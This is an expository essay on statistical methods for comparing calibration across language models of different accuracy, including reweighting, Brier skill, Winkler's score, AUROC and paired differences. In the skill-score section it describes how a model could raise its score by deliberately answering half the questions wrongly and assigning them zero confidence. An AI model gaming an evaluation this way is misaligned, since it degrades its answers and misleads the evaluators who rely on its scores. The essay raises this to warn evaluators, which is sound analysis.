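Statisticians have known about this problem for some time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) discusses what happens when people judge forecasters only after extreme events, such as financial crashes or earthquakes. Forecasters judged this way do best by always predicting disaster.

A simulation of 10,000 cases shows this. One forecaster knows the average of each outcome's distribution and predicts it. Another, the "extremist", knows the same averages but adds 2.5 to every prediction. Over all the cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error is 0.67 and the extremist's is 6.96. On the cases with roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal occurs when the forecasters give full probability distributions and are graded with proper scores.

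If we look only at the false answers, even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident. Selecting answers by their forecast avoids this problem. When a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers it rates at 0.9 will be true, so we can check its calibration on those answers alone.

Lerch and colleagues also cite a theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan that applies directly to reweighting. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. For a true-or-false label, let w₁ be the weight on true answers and w₀ the weight on false ones. If an answer is true with probability t, the expected weighted score for reporting q is:

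w₁t(1 − q)² + w₀(1 − t)q²

This is lowest when:

q = w₁t / (w₁t + w₀(1 − t))

With model A's weights of 0.56 and 5, the best report is 0.5 for an answer that is 90% likely to be true and 0.92 for one that is 99% likely to be true. Tuning a strong model to do well on the reweighted score would therefore train it to understate its confidence.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the honest forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases once it had enough information about each outcome. Likewise, a model that assigns probability 1 to every true answer and 0 to every false one scores 0 under any weights. Reweighting therefore worsens scores most for models whose average confidence roughly matches their accuracy but whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

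### The best case for reweighting

Yang and colleagues borrow reweighting from survey sampling and causal inference, where researchers use it to make two groups comparable before comparing their outcomes. They assume positivity, which means that each model gets some answers right and some wrong. They also assume conditional exchangeability, which means that once we know whether an answer is right, its confidence would be comparable at the other accuracy level. A calibrated model that can't separate true from false answers violates conditional exchangeability, because its confidence would have to change with its accuracy. Real models that are calibrated but imperfect at spotting their mistakes violate it to some degree.

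But many language models aren't like that. Suppose two models say 0.9 for everything, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%. Their raw scores are 0.41 and 0.17. After reweighting to 50% accuracy, both score 0.41. This result makes sense if we want to know whether one model judges its answers better than the other. It is also a good estimate of what the stronger model would score on questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to 50%, if it kept saying 0.9. This case is plausible because many chatbots rarely state a confidence below 0.5.

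Reweighting is therefore a useful stress test for models whose confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, but it is a poor general measure of calibration and a doubtful default. Anyone who uses it should first check whether the stronger model's confidence falls on harder questions. Reporting L₁ and L₀ separately would also help, since they show how a model scores on its true and false answers without requiring a target accuracy.

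Yang and colleagues advise against relying on any one of their methods. They take agreement between methods as a sign that a conclusion is stable, and disagreement to mean that the choice of matching matters. The same-outcomes and reweighting methods agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ECE ranking reversed. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because both methods select or weight by outcome and can be wrong in the same way.

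### Matching by difficulty instead of outcome

Another approach is to match the questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) did this to compare languages instead of models. The study measured how well seven models' confidence separated right from wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. The average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were right half as often.

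Grimbly first discarded correct English answers at random until accuracy matched, which is the equivalent of Yang and colleagues' reweighting. The gap in AUROC didn't change, because AUROC compares true answers with false ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Reweighting by outcome can change how models rank by Brier score or ECE, but not by AUROC.

Grimbly then ranked the English questions by the error rates of 5,226 other models and kept only the hardest, adding easier ones until accuracy matched. The gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong answers on hard English questions. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54. Calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 higher in the African languages over all questions, but 0.09 lower when the comparison used only the hard English questions, because the models answered many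 of those confidently and wrongly. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that confidence often fails to fall as questions get harder.

Finally, Grimbly compared the languages within groups of questions of equal English difficulty. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and weighted the groups. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages in almost every group, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the models' confidence is worse in those languages or the questions are harder for them.

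Choosing questions by other models' errors is safer than choosing them by the outcomes being scored, though Grimbly's matching still uses each model's English results to decide how many questions to keep. Restricting the test to hard questions also changes what AUROC measures, because it removes most of the contribution from a model's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones. Grimbly warns that an accuracy-matched comparison can hide a gap when reported alone, and recommends reporting the raw gap beside an adjusted one.

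### Pairing models that are already similar

The simplest way to control for accuracy is to compare models that happen to have the same accuracy. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) did this in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* to compare causal and masked language models. Causal models, which include today's chatbots, learn to predict the next token, while masked models, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden tokens.

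The test used 7,731 facts, such as where a person died. For each fact, the researchers wrote one sentence per possible answer and chose the one the model gave the highest probability. One of their measures of confidence was the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the top two answers. These are the Brier scores for the margin in the six matched pairs.

| Causal model | Accuracy | Brier score | Masked model | Accuracy | Brier score |
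|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 15.6% | 0.186 | RoBERTa-base | 16.0% | 0.291 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.4% | 0.179 | BERT-base | 18.1% | 0.276 |
| GPT-2 large | 21.5% | 0.163 | RoBERTa-large | 21.1% | 0.278 |
| OPT-350M | 19.0% | 0.177 | BERT-large | 19.3% | 0.285 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 15.5% | 0.224 | ModernBERT-base | 16.8% | 0.289 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 21.6% | 0.182 | ModernBERT-large | 22.0% | 0.262 |

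The causal model scores better in every pair, by 0.065 to 0.115. The uncertainty terms within a pair differ by less than 0.01, so the base rate can't explain the gap. The causal models also scored better in all six comparisons when confidence came from averaging over five wordings of each fact, by 0.03 to 0.10.

This comparison is much more convincing than a reweighted one, because it didn't require discarding or reweighting any answers. It still doesn't show that causal models are better at assessing their own knowledge. Kissling and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that masked models don't directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so the researchers had to build a substitute by hiding one token at a time. The pairs are also matched only on overall accuracy, averaged over the five wordings, so the two models in a pair may have got different facts right.

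The method works only when suitable pairs exist. All twelve models here are small and right less than a quarter of the time, so none of them could be compared this way with a model that is right 90% of the time. Across the full set of models, Kissling and colleagues found that calibration error fell as accuracy rose. They consider this worrying because it suggests that calibration improved mainly as a result of the models being right more often.

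### Judging a shared pool of answers

A shared pool avoids the forecaster's dilemma because every answer counts. Both models have the same labels, so they have the same uncertainty term. The score also stays proper. This is the best of the three methods for comparing how well models judge whether a given answer is true.

The choice of answers still matters. Kadavath and colleagues had four models of different sizes judge answers from all four, and measured how well each model's P(True) separated correct answers from incorrect ones. Larger models were better judges, but whichever model was judging, smaller models' answers were easier to judge. A low base rate of correct answers doesn't by itself explain that finding, because the measure was AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate.

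One explanation is that smaller models make more obvious mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues also suggest that a model's own answers may be hard for it to judge because they lie close to the boundary between what seems right and wrong to it. A model is unlikely to give an answer that it can easily tell is false.

A model can look like a good judge because the answers it is judging are easy. When a pool combines answers from a small and a large model, the large model judges the small one's more obvious mistakes along with its own subtler ones. The small model judges the same answers, but may have trouble spotting its own mistakes. The comparison is a fair test of how well each model judges that pool, but it may overstate how well the large model would judge its own answers.

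The pool also has its own base rate. Take the earlier pair, in which A is right on 80 of 100 questions and B is right on 50 of those 80. The pool contains one answer to each question that both models get right. It contains two answers to each question on which they disagree, at most one of them right, so these questions count twice. If the models' wrong answers are always different, the pool has 150 answers, of which 80 (53%) are true. False answers then make up 47% of the pool, compared with 20% of A's own answers.

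This may explain why the smaller models did so well on the shared pool when confidence came from agreement between samples. A model whose samples rarely agree gives low probabilities to most answers, which helps when many of the answers are false. A larger model that repeats the same mistake in most of its samples gives that mistake a high probability. However, the results that tie on Brier score in that row of the table also have identical ECEs, so some of those figures may be errors too.

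A shared pool doesn't measure how reliable a model's confidence is in its own answers, which are usually the ones a user sees. It also leaves out P(IK), whose label depends on the model.

Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of self-knowledge exists. They compared two similar 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model was slightly more confident on the questions that only it got right. The differences are only five to seven percentage points, but a test in which both models judge the same answers would not detect them.

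## Rescaling the score against each model's own accuracy

Matching models by outcome changes how much each answer counts, whereas a skill score counts every answer equally. It compares a model's Brier score with the score the model would get if it predicted its own overall accuracy for every answer.

### The Brier skill score

That baseline is a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. The Brier skill score is the fraction by which the model's actual score improves on it:

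Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

Higher is better here. Perfect predictions get 1, always stating the accuracy gets 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

The weak model in the earlier example gets 5 of 100 questions right and always assigns a probability of 0.05, so its skill score is 1 − 0.0475/0.0475 = 0. The strong model gets 60 right, and its skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375. The skill score therefore ranks the strong model first, although its raw Brier score was about three times as high, which is worse.

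In Murphy's terms, the skill score is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. A calibrated model has a reliability of 0, so its skill is the share of the variance in the labels that its probabilities account for. Miscalibration lowers the score and can easily make it negative. The frontier model that overestimated its chances on 87 conjectures had a skill of −2.8, even though its AUROC was 0.714.

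The weak model's skill of 0 shows that it predicted how often it would fail, though not on which questions. It had to assign its probabilities before graders checked its answers, while the baseline uses the accuracy they measured afterwards. If it had assigned 0.37 to every answer, its skill would have been −2.2.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the skill score for yes-or-no questions about real events. All the models in that test predict the same events, so they share a baseline, and the skill score puts them in the same order as the Brier score. Rescaling can change a ranking only when the models have different base rates.

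### Overconfident models still gain from accuracy

Dividing the Brier score by a(1 − a) adjusts for the uncertainty term but not for overconfidence. A model that assigns probability 1 to every answer has a Brier score of 1 − a and a skill of 1 − 1/a. Its skill is −1 at 50% accuracy, −0.25 at 80% and −0.05 at 95%, although its confidence is the same in all three cases.

As with the raw Brier score, this improvement is not evidence of better self-assessment. The skill score can therefore rank models in the same order as the raw Brier score even where the outcome matching of Yang and colleagues reverses that order. On their TriviaQA results with stated confidence, Qwen2.5-7B has a skill score of −0.29 and Qwen2.5-72B has −0.01, so the larger model still ranks higher.

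### Small baselines make the score unstable

The baseline shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 1, and at either end the skill score is undefined because its denominator is 0. Near the ends, one answer can largely determine the score. Suppose a model gets 1 of 100 questions right and assigns every answer a 0.01 probability of being true, which gives it a skill score of 0. If it had assigned 0.9 to the one true answer, its score would have been 0.98. For a model with 50% accuracy that always assigns 0.5, the same change to one true answer adds only 0.01. The score of a model that gets 99 of 100 questions right depends just as heavily on its one wrong answer.

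MacKay points out that rescaling also magnifies the penalty for a given error. Stating probabilities that are 0.1 away from the observed frequency always adds 0.01 to the Brier score, but how much it lowers the skill score depends on the model's accuracy.

| Accuracy | Baseline | Skill lost to a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 |

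He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores for sets of events with different frequencies. That seems too strong for two models as different as the ones in the example, but it is a good reason to give little weight to a small difference in skill between a model with 60% accuracy and one with 95%.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, adds that skill scores are biased in small samples. He compares two hypothetical, equally good forecasters using the mean squared error of N numerical forecasts. The average skill of one against the other should be 0, but it is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten forecasts and −0.02 for 100. An experiment with the Brier score also showed a bias.

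He prefers to subtract one score from the other instead of dividing. Here, subtracting the Brier score from the baseline gives 0.09 for the strong model and 0 for the weak one. The difference doesn't grow without bound when accuracy is near 0 or 1, but it can't exceed the baseline. A model with 95% accuracy can get at most 0.0475, so the difference is still hard to compare across models with different accuracies.

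Wheatcroft also objects that often no forecaster can achieve a skill of 1. The same is true on some language-model tests. If any model can only guess the answer to a question, the best honest probability is the chance of guessing right, and the remaining error keeps the skill score below 1.

### What a model could do to raise its skill

Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that the skill score stays proper if the baseline comes from other data, because the baseline is then a constant. With language models, the baseline usually comes from the scored answers themselves, and the skill score is then no longer strictly proper. Its denominator depends on the labels, so mistakes count for more in some samples than in others.

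Suppose a model gives ten answers that each have a 0.9 chance of being true. If we exclude samples in which all ten are true, because the skill score is undefined there, the constant prediction with the best expected skill score is about 0.87. With 100 answers, it is about 0.91. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of this kind of hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The incentive to hedge is therefore a minor flaw in an evaluation with several hundred answers and a reasonable number of mistakes.

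A more serious problem is that a model can change its baseline by choosing worse answers. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on every question and always says 0.9. Its skill is 0. If it deliberately gives a false answer to half the questions and says 0 for those, its accuracy falls to 45%, its Brier score falls to 0.045 and its baseline rises to 0.2475, so its skill rises to 0.82. Its AUROC also rises, from 0.5 to 0.95. The skill score would be a bad training reward on its own, for the same reason as the Brier score, and any report of it should include the accuracy.

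Skill also depends on how varied the questions are. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model gets right 95% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it gets right 5% of the time. The model distinguishes the two types and assigns each answer a 0.95 or 0.05 probability of being correct. On either type alone its skill is 0, because its predictions don't separate right answers from wrong ones within that type. On the whole test its accuracy is 50%, its Brier score is 0.0475 and its skill is 0.81. Distinguishing hard questions from easy ones is a real ability, but the test designer's choice of mix determines whether it raises the skill score a lot or not at all. Pooling several datasets can change the score in the same way.

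### Winkler's asymmetric score

With most proper scores, a calibrated forecaster expects the worst result when the probability is one-half. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), Robert Winkler argued that this makes scores hard to compare between situations, and he designed a family of asymmetric proper scores for which the worst expected result can be at the base rate instead.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the version based on the Brier score to compare assessors, the separate predictors that forecast whether a language model will succeed. Let c be the language model's accuracy and q the prediction for one answer. The first step is to compute how much better the squared error is than it would have been for stating c:

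- For a true answer, this is (1 − c)² − (1 − q)².
- For a false answer, it is c² − q².

The second step is to divide the result by the largest improvement possible in the direction the prediction took, which is (1 − c)² if q is above c and c² otherwise. The score is the average of this ratio over all answers. Always predicting c gives a score of 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

The weak model always states its accuracy, so it gets 0. For the strong model, c is 0.6.

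| Prediction | Label | Answers | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | 45 | 0.94 | 42.2 |
| 0.9 | false | 5 | −2.81 | −14.1 |
| 0.3 | true | 15 | −0.92 | −13.8 |
| 0.3 | false | 35 | 0.75 | 26.3 |

The total is 40.6, so the average is 0.41, close to the Brier skill of 0.375.

To see why this score is strictly proper, suppose an answer is true with probability t. The expected improvement in step one is (c − t)² − (q − t)². If t is above c, any prediction at or below c has an expected improvement of 0 or less. For predictions above c, the divisor is constant, so the best prediction is t. The same argument works in reverse when t is below c. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) notes that the score is strictly proper for any fixed c between 0 and 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues set c to the observed accuracy, so in principle their version has the same small flaw as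 the skill score.

In practice, the two scores differ mainly in how they treat claims of certainty. These are the results for a model that states 1 for every answer.

| Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill score | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −1 |

Winkler's score removes the advantage of accuracy completely in this case, but it penalizes some single mistakes very heavily. If a model with 95% accuracy assigns probability 1 to a false answer, it loses 39 points and needs 39 perfectly judged answers to recover them. If the model makes only a handful of mistakes in the whole test, or if a few labels are wrong, the result could be mostly noise.

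Winkler tried his score on US National Weather Service rain forecasts for 20 cities between 1966 and 1983. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) summarises the results. Across the cities, the correlation with the usual frequency of rain (the base rate) was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.76 for the skill score and 0.44 for Winkler's score. The skill score still depended strongly on the base rate, but part of that dependence may reflect real differences in difficulty, because rain could be easier to forecast in wetter places.

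Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison for six cities between 2005 and 2009. The skill score rose steeply with the frequency of rain (slope 0.95), while Winkler's score hardly rose (slope 0.12). The confidence intervals for Winkler's score were much longer for cities where it rained on less than a tenth of days. But the formula they print has a different divisor, which depends on the forecast, and that version isn't proper. With a base rate of 0.6, a forecaster who believed 0.9 would get the best expected score by stating barely more than 0.6. If they used that version for the six cities, the flat slope is only weak evidence about the score described here.

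### How predictable are language models?

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and trained 12 assessors for each model. The assessors saw only the question text. Most did about as well as always stating the model's accuracy. The best reached a Winkler score of about 0.15 and an AUROC of about 0.7.

Assessors scored high only on accurate models. On models with low accuracy, no assessor scored above 0, and the assessors with the most detailed description of the question did worst. Pacchiardi and colleagues think these assessors overfitted their training data, which would mean that weak models fail in ways that are hard to predict.

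The score may explain part of this pattern. If a model has 10% accuracy and an assessor gives a probability of 0 to an answer that turns out to be true, the assessor loses 19 points. A flexible assessor that often gives probabilities close to 0 can therefore lose many points on a weak model. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it was also high only for accurate models, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

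### Skill scores for 15 models and a human

*ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) shows how much rescaling can matter. It asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and ranked the models by raw Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the human tester had almost the same score, but Gemini was right more often, so its baseline was lower (0.143, compared with 0.208 for the tester).

The paper doesn't report skill scores. The last column below is a new calculation from its rounded averages, so the values are approximate.

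| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.48 |

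Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from a tie for first place to eighth of the 16 participants, and the tester moves to first. Gemini's Brier score varied by 0.012 between runs, or about 0.08 in skill, so its exact place is uncertain, but it trails the tester by much more than 0.08.

The paper also compares every model with a fixed baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating a 25% chance of being correct. Claude Opus 4.1 scores worse than this baseline, but its skill is positive, which means its probabilities score better than a constant forecast of its own accuracy. The comparison with the fixed baseline doesn't show this.

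The mix of questions inflates these skill scores. A quarter of the questions were sums, a quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known book, and the rest were "unknowable", such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. If the tester had stated the right category average for every answer, the result would have been a Brier score of 0.157 and a skill of about 0.30 without any ability to judge individual answers. The tester did clearly better than that. (The category accuracies average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, but using 66% would only raise the tester's skill, to 0.53.)

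GPT-5 Nano's third place among the 16 is more doubtful. It refused 18.7% of the questions, mostly because of copyright, and the paper scores each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is a perfectly calibrated prediction that the model never made. If the averages include these assigned predictions, Nano's skill on the questions it answered was only about 0.22.

One person with internet access and a minute per question is also weak evidence for any claim about humans. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, so the ranking illustrates what rescaling does but isn't a guide to current models.

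### When skill and accuracy give the same ranking

*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) used Brier skill as its primary score. It tested 11 "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer that an application lists, on nine suites of tasks in 122 languages. On one suite, Core12, it compared the ranking of ten models by Brier skill with their ranking by accuracy corrected for guessing. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.96, which means that the two rankings disagreed about only one of the 45 pairs of models.

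This skill score differs from the one above in two ways. It grades the probabilities of all the options instead of only the chosen one, and on Core12 its baseline is random guessing instead of the model's own accuracy. A model therefore gets credit for picking the right option, so we can't conclude from this score that models which answer well also judge their answers well.

In the multi-outcome version of the Brier score, assigning equal probability to all K options gives a score of 1 − 1/K. Let C be the accuracy corrected for guessing, so that C is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

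- A model that always gives its chosen option a probability of 1 has a skill of 2C − 1.
- A calibrated model that always gives its chosen option the same probability, and spreads the rest evenly, has a skill of C².

Both skills rise with C, and they differ by (1 − C)². At C = 0.8 they are 0.60 and 0.64, so even fixing complete overconfidence would add only 0.04, much less than a modest gain in accuracy would. The agreement on Core12 is therefore close to what we should expect from the definition. It shows that the choice of score hardly affected that ranking, but we can learn very little from it about self-assessment.

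At lower accuracy, a model can do much better than guessing and still have a low Brier skill. Laya, a small model, answered 32% of the questions correctly in MASSIVE, a 60-option task where guessing would get under 2%, but its Brier skill was only 0.030. If it had given every answer a confidence of 32%, matching its accuracy, its Brier skill would have been about 0.095.

In *ConfidenceBench*, by contrast, the baseline can be each model's own accuracy. Its 15 models form 105 pairs. The raw Brier score ranks 11 of these pairs differently from accuracy, and the skill score ranks 24 differently. Rescaling weakened the link between score and accuracy but left much of it in place. The more accurate models may have been better at judging their answers, or the less accurate ones may just have been penalized more for overconfidence.

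Šuppa and Kopčan also warn against comparing skill scores from different suites. Some suites use guessing as the baseline and others use the base rate, which is much harder to beat. Jev came second on Core12 with 0.688 but scored −0.428 on a suite about the intensity of emotions.

### AUROC and accuracy-rejection curves

AUROC needs no baseline, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it suitable for comparing models with different accuracies. But it ignores calibration, and it is noisy when very few answers are true or very few are false. A varied set of questions also raises AUROC, just as it raises the skill score.

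A user often wants to know how many answers they can accept without too many mistakes. An accuracy-rejection curve shows this. It starts with the accuracy on all the questions, then plots the accuracy on those that remain as questions are removed, lowest predictions first.

Without rejections, the strong model is right 60% of the time. If a user rejects the 50 answers with a prediction of 0.3, accuracy on the rest is 90%. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the share of answers that a user can accept at a given error rate the "predictably valid region". At a 10% error rate, this region covers 50% of the strong model's answers and none of the weak model's.

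They also use the area under the whole curve, which is 0.81 for the strong model and 0.05 for the weak one if tied answers are ordered randomly. In the earlier example, this measure doesn't reward deliberate mistakes. When the model with 90% accuracy spoils half its answers, its area falls from 0.90 to 0.76, while its skill and AUROC go up.

The area rises with a model's accuracy as well as with its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 85% of the time and gives every answer the same probability has an area of 0.85, higher than the strong model's, even though it can't pick out its mistakes. The predictably valid region can rank either model higher, depending on the error rate allowed. If a user allows 20% errors, they can accept every answer from the 85% model and half of the strong model's. If they allow only 10%, they can accept none from the 85% model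 but still half from the strong one. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that rankings changed in this way in their own results. They also found that the region shrank drastically, even for the best models, when they allowed 10% errors or fewer.

Like AUROC, the curve ignores calibration, because whoever draws it picks the cut-off after seeing the labels. A real user has to pick the cut-off in advance, and it may not carry over to new questions. Šuppa and Kopčan chose cut-offs that allowed a 5% error rate on English examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On the German and French versions, the same cut-offs gave error rates between 7.8% and 12.4%.

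For models that judge their own answers, a sensible minimum is to report accuracy, Brier skill, AUROC, and the number of true and false answers. The table lists the question each measure suits and the results for the two example models.

| Question | Measure | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the model right? | Accuracy | 5% | 60% |
| How close are its probabilities to the labels? | Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.15 |
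| Do its probabilities match the observed frequencies? | Reliability or ECE | 0 | 0 |
| How much better are they than always stating its accuracy? | Brier skill score | 0 | 0.375 |
| How much better are they, with claims of certainty penalised equally at any accuracy? | Winkler's score | 0 | 0.41 |
| Do true answers get higher probabilities than false ones? | AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| What share of answers can a user accept with at most 10% errors? | Predictably valid region | 0% | 50% |
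| How accurate are the accepted answers, averaged over all rejection rates? | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | 0.05 | 0.81 |

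## When Brier scores averaged over prompts are a fair comparison

Skill scores and AUROC help when two models have different labels. In many comparisons, both methods judge the same answers, so the labels are the same and the raw Brier score averaged over prompts is usually enough.

### Two methods judging the same answers

Suppose a developer collects 500 answers from one model and wants to know whether P(True) or a stated confidence gives better probabilities for them. The base rate is the same for both methods, so the uncertainty terms cancel:

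Score A − score B = (reliability A − reliability B) − (resolution A − resolution B)

Method A can get the lower score only by being better calibrated, better at separating true answers from false ones, or both. Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of comparison between three ways of asking one model for P(True).

The result still depends on the model and the questions. Yang, Wu and colleagues compared P(IK) taken from a stated number with P(IK) taken from the token probability of "Yes" on TriviaQA. The token probability had a better Brier score than the stated number for Olmo-3-7B (0.170 against 0.272) but a worse one for Qwen3-8B (0.325 against 0.246). Both comparisons are fair, but we can't infer from them which method would suit a third model.

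The labels in that experiment were success rates, estimated from 100 sampled answers per question. An estimated rate is noisy. If the true rate is μ and the estimate comes from k samples, the noise adds an average of μ(1 − μ)/k to the squared error of every prediction. For μ = 0.5, this is 0.025 with ten samples and 0.0025 with 100. In a result from February 2026, Yang, Wu and colleagues show how to remove this bias by subtracting the following amount for each question, where m is the estimated rate:

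m(1 − m)/(k − 1)

This correction depends only on the labels, so it lowers every method's score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking of methods within one model and dataset.

This kind of noise can matter a lot when comparing models, especially if each label comes from a single sampled answer, because the extra term is then the full μ(1 − μ). Suppose one model always gets the same half of the questions right, and another has a 50% chance on every question. If both predict their success rates perfectly, the first scores 0 and the second 0.25. Both would score 0 if their predictions were compared with the success rates themselves.

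### Calculating a paired difference

When two methods judge the same answers, the best way to compare them is to average the difference between their squared errors on each answer. For instance, suppose the strong model in the earlier example judges 500 of its own answers. It gives 250 of them a probability of 0.9, and 90% of those are true. It gives the other 250 a probability of 0.3, and 30% of those are true. The second method gives all 500 answers a probability of 0.6, the model's accuracy.

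| Prediction | Label | Answers | Error of 0.6 minus error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | 225 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | false | 25 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | true | 75 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | false | 175 | 0.27 |

The differences add up to 45, so the model's own predictions are better by an average of 45/500 = 0.09. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.232, which gives a standard error of 0.232/√500, or about 0.010. A 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.11.

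Pairing makes little difference here, because treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.011. It helps much more when the methods make similar predictions. Suppose the second method gives a probability of 0.8 wherever the first gives 0.9, and their other predictions are identical. The first is better by 0.005, with a paired standard error of 0.002. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.013, and the difference would look like noise.

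In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026; not the Murphy of the three-part split) ran 12 versions of an AI forecasting system five times each on 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and differences between versions for less than 3%. Comparing systems on the same questions removes the variation between questions from the comparison. Murphy notes that most earlier work on AI forecasting overlooked this.

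### Repeated samples and rewordings

The standard error above assumes 500 separate questions. If the 500 answers are five samples for each of 100 questions, they contain less information, because a method that misjudges one sample will probably misjudge the others too. Rewording a question five times has the same effect.

In the extreme case, all five differences for a question are identical. There are then only 100 independent differences, and the standard error is 0.232/√100 = 0.023 instead of 0.010. In general, with m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between their differences, the standard error grows by a factor of:

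√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With five answers per question and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the standard error is 1.7 times as large as it would be if the answers were independent. An analyst can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the differences within each question and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. The analyst can also use the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole questions, with all their answers, instead of single answers.

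Questions can also be related. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting test with 72,136 yes-or-no markets that belong to only 1,367 events. One event may be a basketball championship with a separate market for each team, only one of which can win. Murphy's questions include some about the temperature at 29 French weather stations, whose readings have an average correlation of 0.93. A warm week in France would change many of the labels at once, so treating the stations as independent would make the result look too certain.

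### Different models judging the same statements

Comparing two models is also fair if they judge the same statements or forecast the same events. The labels are again identical, so the model with the lower score gave better probabilities overall. But the score reflects both how well a model distinguishes true statements from false ones and how well calibrated its probabilities are.

Suppose half the statements in a set are true. One model assigns every statement a probability of 1 or 0 and is right 80% of the time. Another assigns probabilities of 0.7 or 0.3 and is well calibrated.

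| | Certain model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The scores are almost the same, but the certain model is better at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Changing its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower its score to 0.16, while recalibration can't improve the calibrated model's score. Someone who can recalibrate the probabilities should choose the certain model, but someone who has to use them as given might reasonably prefer the calibrated one.

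Whether a comparison is fair also depends on what the models can look up. In Prophet Arena, every model gets the same news reports and market prices for an event, so that the scores reflect reasoning and calibration instead of search skills. Other tests let each system do its own research, which is fair for comparing complete systems, but a better score may come from a better search tool.

Giving every model the market price also makes the scores more alike, because a model can repeat it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the figure comes from the people who run the test.

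### Averages over easy and hard questions

Even when the labels are identical, an average doesn't always show which questions each forecaster is good at. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about rare events, which happen 5% of the time, and 50 questions with even odds. One forecaster predicts the outcome of every rare-event question perfectly but answers 0.5 on the rest. The other answers 0.05 on every rare-event question but does better than chance on the even-odds questions.

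| | Rare-event expert | Even-odds expert |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, even odds | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average Brier score | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Skill, rare events | 1 | 0 |
| Skill, even odds | 0 | 0.4 |

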